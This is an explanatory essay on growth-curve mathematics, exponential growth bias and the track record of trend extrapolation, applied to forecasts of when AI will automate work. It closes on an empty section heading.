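# Exponential growth and forecasts of AI-driven automation: why experts disagree about timing

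## What is exponential growth, and which other curves resemble it?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and so do bacteria in a fresh dish until the food runs low. Several measures of artificial intelligence have also doubled at fairly regular intervals for some years, and many forecasts of automation extend one of those curves until it reaches a level that matters, such as the point where software can do a month of an engineer's work unaided. A far more demanding level is the point where machines can design, build and repair machines without people, which informed forecasters put anywhere from a few years to many decades away. Much of that disagreement is about AI and robots themselves, but some of it arises because curves that look alike today can reach the same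 level years apart, or never reach it.

The most common measure in these forecasts is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

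### Four curves

Let A stand for whatever is growing (people, dollars, robots, hours of task length) and dA/dt for the speed at which it grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, fits three of the four curves into one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly size affects the speed of growth.

When r = 0, the same amount k is added in each unit of time, whatever the current size, as in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. This is linear growth: A(t) = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting amount. For example, the total number of cars a factory has built grows linearly if it makes a thousand every month.

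When r = 1, the speed of growth is proportional to size, and growth is exponential. The textbook formula is A(t) = A₀ × e^(kt), but A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/D) is more convenient for forecasting, where D is the doubling time (about 0.69 divided by k). A quantity that starts at 1 grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 over successive doubling times. This happens when the growing quantity produces its own increase, as when bacteria divide into more bacteria or interest earns interest.

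Exponential does not mean fast. A town that grows 1% a year is growing exponentially and needs 70 years to double. A seven-month doubling time, on the other hand, means growth of over 200% a year, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out. (The paper goes on to describe AI systems as becoming over three times more capable each year. What triples is the length of the tasks, and whether a system that handles tasks three times as long is three times as capable is a separate matter.)

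With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so doubling times shrink, fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For r = 2 the curve is A(t) = C / (t* − t), where t* is that date and C is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord's example is a toy model in which digital researchers speed up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the formula gives infinite speed by the end of the fourth year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also names AI that improves AI as a possible source of hyperbolic growth, but calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

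Using a hyperbola to model growth doesn't require believing that growth will become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this, and treats a hyperbola as a formula that may describe one period very well and then stop working. World population roughly followed this pattern. In 1960, three researchers fitted a hyperbola to population estimates going back about two thousand years, and the formula reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a later re-examination of the model, the curve did fit the data available at the time, but the actual population diverged from it around 2000 because the model included no limit on resources.

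The logistic curve, or S-curve, has such a limit. It takes exponential growth and multiplies it by the share of room still left:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

The logistic curve is A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling, A₀ is the starting value and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Bacteria in a closed dish roughly follow it, as does the spread of a product that eventually runs out of new customers. Early on, the ceiling hardly slows growth. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of a pure exponential's. At 10% it is 90%, which would stretch a doubling time of seven months to a little under eight. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, and flattens from there.

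In this table all four curves start at 1 and reach 2 in year 4.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 0.25 a year) | 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Logistic (ceiling of 10) | 1 | 1.43 | 2 | 2.73 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 7.40 | 9.35 |
| Exponential (doubles every 4 years) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – | – |

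Someone measuring in years 0, 2 and 4, with an error of 10% either way, could not tell which of the four curves the data followed. By year 8 the curves' values range from 3 to infinity, but the logistic and the exponential still differ by only a tenth. The logistic curve's ceiling becomes obvious only years later.

Some curves lie between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord describes one where dA/dt is proportional to A × log A. Its doubling times shrink, so it eventually outgrows every exponential. But they shrink only roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and those fractions add up without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Evidence that doubling times are getting shorter is therefore not, on its own, evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

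The shape of a growth curve also depends on what is measured. A percentage score on a test cannot exceed 100, so it must eventually level off, however capable the system becomes. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, this is why METR instead measures task length, which has no upper bound. Even if effective computing power grows exponentially, capability could grow linearly, exponentially, or somewhere in between, according to *From AGI to ASI*.

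### Why an exponential is straight on a logarithmic scale

An ordinary axis gives equal distances to equal amounts: 0, 10, 20, 30. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit evenly spaced. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

log₂ A(t) = log₂ A₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. Each doubling lifts the line by the same step and takes the same time. Analysts also use this in reverse: they plot the logarithm of their data against the date, find the best straight line and read the doubling time off its slope, which is how Kwa and colleagues arrived at theirs. On the same axes a hyperbola bends upwards, while linear and logistic growth bend downwards.

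On an ordinary axis, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. Consider a chart 20 centimetres high that shows twenty doublings, from 1 to about a million. After ten doublings, the line has reached 1,024, which is a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom, or roughly the thickness of the ink. The last doubling fills the top ten centimetres, because each doubling adds an amount equal to the total so far.

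The bend where the curve seems to take off, however, comes from the scale of the chart, not from any event in the process. Cutting the chart off after the tenth doubling and stretching what remains to 20 centimetres makes the bend reappear ten doublings earlier.

Logarithmic charts, however, make large errors look small. If those twenty doublings are spread evenly over 20 centimetres, a data point that is wrong by a factor of two sits one centimetre off the line. That looks like a decent fit, even if the error is the difference between one week of work and two.

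### How long until the target?

Most curve-based forecasts ask when a growing quantity will reach some target. To get the answer, put the target in place of A(t) in the exponential formula and divide both sides by the present level:

2^(t/D) = target / present level

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings it contains. Taking it on both sides and multiplying by D gives

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present level)

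Suppose an AI model can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours (about twelve of METR's 167-hour work-months). Reaching the target requires a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings (32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048). That would take about 28 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 49 months if it is seven.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, acknowledges in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that people have accused it of relying too heavily on straight lines. It replies that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

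### Where two forecasters can part ways

Two people can use this formula and still disagree about the starting level, the target, the doubling time, or whether growth will stay exponential. Some of these disagreements change the forecast date much more than others.

Getting the starting level wrong changes the forecast date surprisingly little. If the true figure today is 8 hours rather than 16, the target is one doubling further away, which adds four or seven months, depending on the doubling time. Even a tenfold error adds only 3.3 doublings, or between 13 and 23 months. Requiring higher reliability has a similar effect. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that if AI agents can complete a task 50% of the time now, they should complete it 80% of the time after two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month pace.

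The target works the same way because only the ratio matters, so raising it from one work-year to ten adds the same 3.3 doublings. Forecasts from people who mean quite different things by "automation" can therefore be closer together than one might expect, provided both targets lie on the curve. It isn't clear that any number of hours of software work corresponds to a robot that can repair a pump, and a forecaster who thinks none does can't use the formula to predict one. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* stays closer to what the measure covers, first estimating what time horizon and reliability would amount to a "superhuman coder" and then when the trend will get there.

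The doubling time has a larger effect because it multiplies the whole forecast. Moving from four months to seven makes every forecast 75% longer. That adds 21 months to the forecast for the work-year and five years to the forecast for a target twenty doublings away.

These estimates assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, task length reaches a work-year after about three years instead of four. The curve is then a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in just under six years. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, task length reaches a work-year after about five and a half years. If it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it never reaches a work-year.

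Researchers have made arguments for the curve bending in either direction. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point had already passed in June 2025. They present this as a sign that the exponential forecast is fragile, though they still consider continued exponential growth plausible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues for an upward bend on large software projects whose results are easy to check. It reasons that an AI system that can keep noticing and fixing its own mistakes has no obvious limit on how long a task it can finish, so past some point each doubling should come more easily than the last. Both arguments are about the process that produces the data, and the only way to include them in the formula is to choose a different curve.

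### Capability, affordability and use

Two forecasters who agree on the curve may still be predicting the dates of different events. A capability exists once some system has done the task at the stated success rate, whatever it cost. It becomes affordable when the system does the task for less than a person would charge. It is in wide use when most of the firms or households that need it have it.

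The time horizon measures only a model's capability under test conditions. Kwa and colleagues warn that realistic tasks rarely come with automatic scoring and often demand high reliability. A two-day job is within a model's time horizon if the model succeeds at it half the time, but an employer may still have no use for that model.

Cost can also fall exponentially, and the same formula then estimates when a technology becomes affordable. As an invented example, suppose a robot first carries out a difficult repair in 2031 at ten times a mechanic's price, and the cost halves every 18 months. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 halvings, or about five years, so the robot matches the mechanic's price in about 2036. Widespread use would come later, because workshops own equipment with years of life left in it, somebody has to learn to run the new machines, and insurers and regulators need persuading.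 If that takes another decade, the robots are common in 2046. Forecasters who agree on all these facts could still publish 2031, 2036 or 2046, depending on whether they are dating the first successful repair, the matching price or common use.

The wording of a forecast sometimes makes clear which event it predicts. In surveys, for instance, AI researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition sets a condition on price but doesn't require that anyone has bought the machines.

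## Why do some people expect straight lines and others exponential curves?

Few people use the formula for exponential growth when they read about an epidemic, a debt or a new AI model. They guess, and since the 1970s psychologists and economists have found that people usually guess too low. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined this error, called exponential growth bias, as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) uses their definition in its review of the research on epidemics.

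### How far off are the guesses?

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele ran an experiment on 227 Swiss university students, excluding those in mathematical and technical subjects, which they report in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021). The students had to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases of a disease a country would have in 30 days if it started with 974. Among students told that cases grew by 26% a day, the median guess was 15,000, while the right answer was 999,253. Other students were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth. Their median guess was 256,000, still much too low against a right answer of 997,376. It equals the result of rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times instead of ten.

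The full experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) had 459 students. About half of them answered the reverse question of how long it would take the country to reach a million cases.

| Question | Growth given as | Right answer | Median guess | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
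| Cases after 30 days | doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases after 30 days | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases after 30 days | doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Days until a million cases | 26% a day | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Days until a million cases | doubling every 3 days | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Forecasters of automation also mostly ask the reverse question, using a doubling time to estimate a date. Exponential growth bias therefore seems to be weakest on the kind of question that AI forecasts try to answer, at least when people are given the doubling time.

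Students greatly underestimated the effect of a change in the growth rate. When Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day, the median guess was 8,600, while the right answer is about 986,000.

It isn't obvious what people are doing when they guess. Purely linear thinking would add 253 cases (26% of 974) every day and arrive at about 8,600 after 30 days, and the median guess of 15,000 is higher than that. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria, who published one of the earliest studies of the bias in 1975, proposed that people do multiply, but with too small an exponent. Schonger and Sele give their formula, which in words is

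guess = α × starting value × (1 + growth rate)^(β × time)

with α at least 1 and β above 0 and no greater than 1. Someone who gets everything right has α = β = 1. Stango and Zinman keep α at 1, so that β alone measures the bias. On their version, a guess of 15,000 means a β of 0.39, as if the disease had spread for 12 days instead of 30. At 9% a day, the median guess of 5,000 means a β of 0.63, or 19 days. People fell further behind when growth was faster, and no single β fits even this one group of students.

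Unpaid debt also grows exponentially. Someone who owes $1,000 at 20% interest and pays nothing for ten years might expect to owe $3,000, but would owe $6,192. Stango and Zinman found that households more prone to this error borrowed more and saved less.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because they pictured a nearly straight line that wasn't steep enough. Some of this error may come from poor memory of the news, which can't affect answers to a question about an invented country.

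The futurist Roy Amara said that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run, an adage the roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). This would happen if people expected progress to follow a straight line and the technology followed an exponential curve that started below the line and later crossed it. But the adage is not a measurement, and it would also fit technologies that are merely slow to catch on.

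### Does it help to know about the bias?

Most of the Swiss students knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but most still underestimated it themselves. Of those who worked with growth rates, 90% guessed too low, and 83% said afterwards that most other participants had done so. Of those who worked with doubling times, 67% guessed too low, and 91% said that most others had.

Instruction reduces the bias somewhat. In a second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and told them that US cases were doubling every three days. The warned group's guesses curved upwards more than the other group's, but still not enough. In a third study, everyone knew the doubling time and had to predict the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who first wrote down a number for every third day gave final estimates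 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. Working through the doublings one at a time may help more than a warning. Earlier researchers had mostly found the bias hard to reduce, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that people were readier to learn because the epidemic was frightening.

A logarithmic chart, on which exponential growth is a straight line, should also help. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of simulated outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, guesses were close with a logarithmic axis and well short with an ordinary one. For the fastest outbreaks, the logarithmic axis produced clearly better guesses only when compared with an ordinary axis that extended far above the data, as happens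 when a chart also has to fit a country with a much larger outbreak. Growth in all of these simulations was gradually slowing, which made the task easier for people who tend to underestimate growth.

Logarithmic charts cause mistakes of their own. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 Lithuanian students a chart of outbreaks in the Czech Republic and two other countries, and asked which of the two the Czech outbreak would come to resemble. With a logarithmic axis, 96% chose correctly, compared with 60% with an ordinary one. But only 42% could read a value off the logarithmic chart, compared with 86% for the ordinary one, and students with the logarithmic chart overestimated the number of future cases. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, but they learned more from a short lesson given to both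 groups.

### When the flatter guess is right

The growth in all of these experiments was exponential or close to it, because the researchers had designed it that way or had chosen a week when it was. The participants had to calculate the growth, and did so badly, but nobody asked them whether it would last. So the experiments can't show whether a given technology is growing exponentially, and a person who expects AI progress to slow down has not necessarily made the students' mistake.

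Recorded US Covid infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000 during March 2020, according to Lammers and colleagues, and were doubling every three days in the second half of the month. At that pace the virus would have infected every American by early May, but growth slowed long before then. Someone who underestimated exponential growth in March may therefore have made a better forecast for May than someone who calculated it correctly.

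Trend damping is psychologists' term for the tendency to continue a rising series less steeply than it has risen so far. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested several explanations for it in experiments and argued that it is at least partly an adaptation to a world in which trends usually flatten. When a series was shallow or already slowing, people in their studies made the opposite error and continued it too steeply. This is hard to explain if people simply fail to move far enough from the last number they saw.

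Statisticians damp trends on purpose. A damped-trend method predicts the value h periods ahead as

current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × current trend

where φ is a number a little below 1, so each period adds less than the one before. In forecasting competitions, in which rival methods predict the hidden later part of thousands of real series, methods of this kind have done consistently well.

The same method works on doublings. In the earlier example, a 16-hour time horizon that doubled every seven months reached a work-year in about four years. If φ is 0.9 for each seven-month period (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the horizon takes about eight years instead, and it can never exceed 8,192 hours because it can add at most nine doublings. A forecaster could defend either date without making a mathematical error.

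Damping has a poor record in some well-known cases, however. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collects forecasts that flattened a trend too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. Forecasts of solar power made the same mistake about a rising trend. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons also flattened too early, as the next model to come out did better than the curve allowed. Alexander also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for a faster plane. He concludes that every exponential eventually flattens, but seldom at the moment when somebody is analysing it.

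### Where the habit of exponential reasoning comes from

If untrained people tend to expect straight lines, those who expect exponential curves must have learned to. Most of them learned it from computing, though the idea is older. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to build a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later calculated that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the US Air Force began in the early 1950s to plot past progress in aircraft and extend the curves, because it had to decide what to fund decades before a new plane could fly.

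Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) argue in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that Moore's law "created a popular perception of exponential progress" in information technology generally. The law began as a 1965 forecast by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Denning (2017) writes that the forecast held for its first ten years, and that Moore then revised the doubling time to two years. The familiar figure of 18 months comes from Moore's colleague David House and referred to chip speed, which stopped following the pattern around 2000 when faster chips began to overheat.

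The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned that perception into a theory, the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off, another takes over and improves faster, so the S-curves add up to unbroken exponential growth. A talk printed in Partisan Review's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) applies this argument to chips, predicting that Moore's law will end when transistors are a few atoms wide but that exponential growth in computing will continue. Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extended the law back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

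The theory answers a real objection, since a limit on one kind of chip need not be a limit on computing. But it is hard to predict from the theory when the next technology will arrive, or to show that there must be one. The airspeed record also rose through a series of S-curves, from propellers to ramjets, but that series ended.

Kurzweil also uses "exponential" loosely, according to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed that computing had grown exponentially, Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi had called the growth linear. As proof, he compared a 1967 computer that cost several million dollars with a recent one that cost $2,000 and was 4,000 times faster. The improvement is enormous, but two points can't establish exponential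 growth, because other growth curves can pass through them too. MIRI adds that readers of books like Kurzweil's often conclude that all information technologies grow exponentially, which they do not.

Kurzweil's most persistent critic has been Theodore Modis, a forecaster who says he may have fitted more S-curves to data than anyone in history. Modis thinks that competition and natural limits bend every growth curve, and that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis's method has also produced forecasts that missed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population, a figure he offered as a rough notion. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Kurzweil and Modis disagree about which past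 cases a new technology resembles. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain their disagreement, because both can do the mathematics.

### Brooks on "exponentialism"

In a 2017 essay on AI predictions, Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, listed exponential thinking among seven common errors. People prone to what he calls "exponentialism" assume that exponential growth will continue, and use that assumption to justify almost any forecast. But growth can stop when it reaches a physical limit or when nobody has a reason to pay for more.

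In *The Other Exponentials* (MIT Technology Review, 2004), Brooks himself extrapolated from the storage of a $400 iPod, Apple's portable music player, which had doubled from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 20 by early 2004. Thirteen more yearly doublings would have given the 2017 model about 160,000 gigabytes. No such device existed, since hardly anyone wanted to carry that much music.

Brooks (2026) gives another example, quantum computing, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In 2001 a quantum computer factored the number 15, which has four binary digits. By late 2024, he reports, the record was a number with 35. Each extra binary digit doubles the size of the number, so the record doubled 31 times in 23 years, or about once every nine months. That is not much slower than the seven-month doubling that METR found for time horizons. But the smallest numbers that protect internet traffic have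 1,024 binary digits, which is another 989 doublings. Brooks thinks it could take another 500 years to reach them, and at the rate he gives it would take over 700. The size of the numbers has grown exponentially, but codebreaking depends on the number of digits, which has grown by little more than one a year.

Brooks has also failed to foresee exponential growth, as he readily admits. When he made his first dated predictions in 2018, SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times. Eight years later the total was 582, growth of about 38% a year.

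Research results, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the world economy all move at different speeds. Brooks's broader complaint is that people take a curve for one of these and apply it to another without noticing. He thinks it takes decades to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the economy.

### Is AI progress like an epidemic?

Julian Schrittwieser's *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, published in September 2025, is the best-known recent defence of exponential reasoning about AI. Schrittwieser is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that he compared talk of an AI bubble with the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when politicians and journalists carried on as normal long after the trend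 had made the pandemic's scale obvious. He supported this with results from several evaluations on which AI models were still improving exponentially.

The comparison works well as a point about public reactions. The low number of cases in early March 2020 was little help in predicting April's, and a list of what AI models get wrong today is little help in predicting what they will get wrong several doublings from now. But Schrittwieser's argument also assumes that the growth will continue, and epidemiologists had stronger grounds for that assumption than AI forecasters do.

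Epidemics grow by a known mechanism. In an interview with TED, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski explains the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. If it is 2.5 and each round of infection takes five days, cases double roughly every four days. The same mechanism also limits growth. Once 60% of people are immune, each case infects only one other on average (40% of 2.5), and growth stops. Epidemiologists can therefore estimate both the growth rate and the ceiling from facts about the disease, before the curve bends. In March 2020, Italy's neighbours could also see how the epidemic might continue by looking at Italy, which was further along. Forecasters of AI have no such example, because no country is a few years ahead of the rest of the world in AI.

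Even with a mechanism, the forecasts were less certain than they looked. In *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, Bhide objects that both the form of the equation and the reproduction number change because people change their behaviour. He points out that website visits early in the 1999 internet bubble also fitted an exponential.

An infected person produces new infections directly, but an AI model can't yet produce its successor without a great deal of human work. People build the next model with money from investors who expect a return, and the growth continues for as long as they keep finding the money, chips and ideas. If AI systems took over AI research, the process would be more like contagion, because each generation would help to make the next. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, argued in 1983 that we could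 be surer of the outcome than of the processes that would lead to it, as Fisher and Severini recount. Confidence in an epidemic forecast, by contrast, comes from knowing how the disease spreads.

According to Astral Codex Ten, AI's growth is less well understood than an epidemic's, but it is not a complete mystery. Forecasters know what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them, but they are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. Nobody really knows why models improve so regularly as they get larger, or whether that improvement might stop.

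For a process that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend would probably last about another seven years. Under the simplest version of the rule, the chance that it breaks within the next x years is x / (7 + x), or 22% for the next two years. The work-year target is 28 months away if the doubling time is four months, and 49 months away if it is seven, which makes the chance of a break before then 25% or 37%. For a target twenty doublings away, the chance is about 49% or 63%. These figures depend on the assumed start date and on treating AI as a black box, which someone with a good model of chips, money and research would have no reason to do.

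## How well have exponential trends predicted other technologies?

Lindy's law uses only the age of a trend. Cost records allow a better test, because a researcher can extend the curve from a past date, using only earlier data, and compare the result with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and beer.

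### Forecasting the past

They start from a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. On a logarithmic scale that is a straight line sloping downwards, and actual costs stray from it. If the straying were temporary, costs would return to the old line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

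log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative when costs are falling. The shock is random, and K is its standard deviation, or typical size. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ × μ to today's log cost, so the forecast trend continues at the same rate instead of slowing as a damped trend would.

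Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and also because the forecaster has to estimate μ from a limited number m of past yearly changes. Together these give

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the shocks. The second comes from the error in μ, which repeats every year and so grows with the square of the horizon. More data shrinks only the second term. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the brackets come to 100 with five past changes and to 30 with forty. (A further factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), allows for having to estimate K as well, and matters only when m is small.)

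In their main test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Adding one parameter for this persistence, with the same value for every technology, made the predicted errors match the actual ones. However, they chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is weaker evidence than the match in how errors grow.

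Their own example is solar modules, meaning the panels without installation. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the log cost should fall by 1.7. That multiplies the price by e^(−1.7), or 0.18, and gives $0.15. The expected squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, and the allowance for persistent shocks raises it to 1.07. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 1.03. Two standard deviations either way cover about 95% of outcomes, which here means dividing or multiplying the price by almost eight. The same calculation for earlier years gives this table, in 2013 dollars:

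| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The forecast implied about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By the end of 2023, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for less than 15 cents a watt, seven years ahead of the central forecast but within its range. That range is very wide, even though the forecast used more than three decades of data on one of the best-known trends in technology.

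Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. The typical shock, K, averages a little over three-quarters of the yearly improvement. Forecast errors measured in years of progress are therefore about the same for fast and slow technologies. For a technology with 16 past yearly changes, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about four years of progress. In roughly two cases out of three, the technology would reach the cost forecast for year ten between year six and year fourteen.

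All of these results are about cost per unit, which Farmer and Lafond chose because they had the data and could compare it across technologies. They didn't test whether a measure of capability, such as the time horizon, keeps doubling.

### Did the choice of technologies flatter the method?

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database that included whatever cost records its compilers could find. They then kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen clearly enough, over the whole record, to pass a statistical test. The 13 that failed included crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear power.

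This filter favours technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have applied it because it uses data from later years. The test therefore measures how well a trend predicts costs for a technology that keeps improving. It provides much less evidence about how likely a promising technology is to keep improving. The results changed little when Farmer and Lafond repeatedly discarded a random half of the technologies, but every technology in that check had already passed the filter. Even among these technologies, progress was somewhat slower than the method predicted for horizons beyond 11 years.

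The sample is also lopsided towards chemicals and metals, which make up nearly three-quarters of the 53. Many of those records come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis made many chemicals more expensive to produce. Geothermal power is one of the steadiest improvers in the sample, with costs falling by about 5% a year for 26 years. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, listed all 514 geothermal plants from the past seventy years and found costs for 206 of them. They estimate that construction costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of the world's geothermal capacity, with a margin of error from about 3% to 41%. The two records may measure different things, but anyone who had only the first would have wrongly concluded that plants were getting cheaper to build.

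### Does cost follow time or production?

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes got cheaper as factories built more of them. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, says that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, and the thousandth unit costs $100, then the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth costs $64. As an equation,

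log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

where ω is negative for a technology that gets cheaper with experience. For solar modules ω is about −0.38, which means a 23% fall per doubling.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used the random-walk method to compare the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law had only a slight advantage, even though its forecasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

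The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially, and summing it over the years smooths out most of the fluctuations. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of ω × r. For solar modules that product is −0.38 × 0.318, or −0.121, and the drift Lafond and colleagues measured directly (on a longer record than the 2015 one) is also −0.121. As long as production grows steadily, no one can tell from the data whether costs fall because time passes or because factories gain experience.

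The difference matters when the growth rate of production changes. If that rate halved, Wright's law would predict that solar modules get about 6% cheaper each year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. So anyone who extends a cost curve through time is assuming, often without saying so, that customers will keep buying exponentially more. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, states this assumption explicitly. It forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, provided that the total payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year. Forecasts of cheap robots should likewise state that they depend on continued growth in production.

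Cause and effect are also unsettled in Wright's law. Experience may cut costs, but lower costs also attract buyers and so increase production. Lafond and colleagues stress that causation has not been established, although the correlation is solid, and they cite research on technologies that improved a good deal without much production.

### Have experts done better than the curves?

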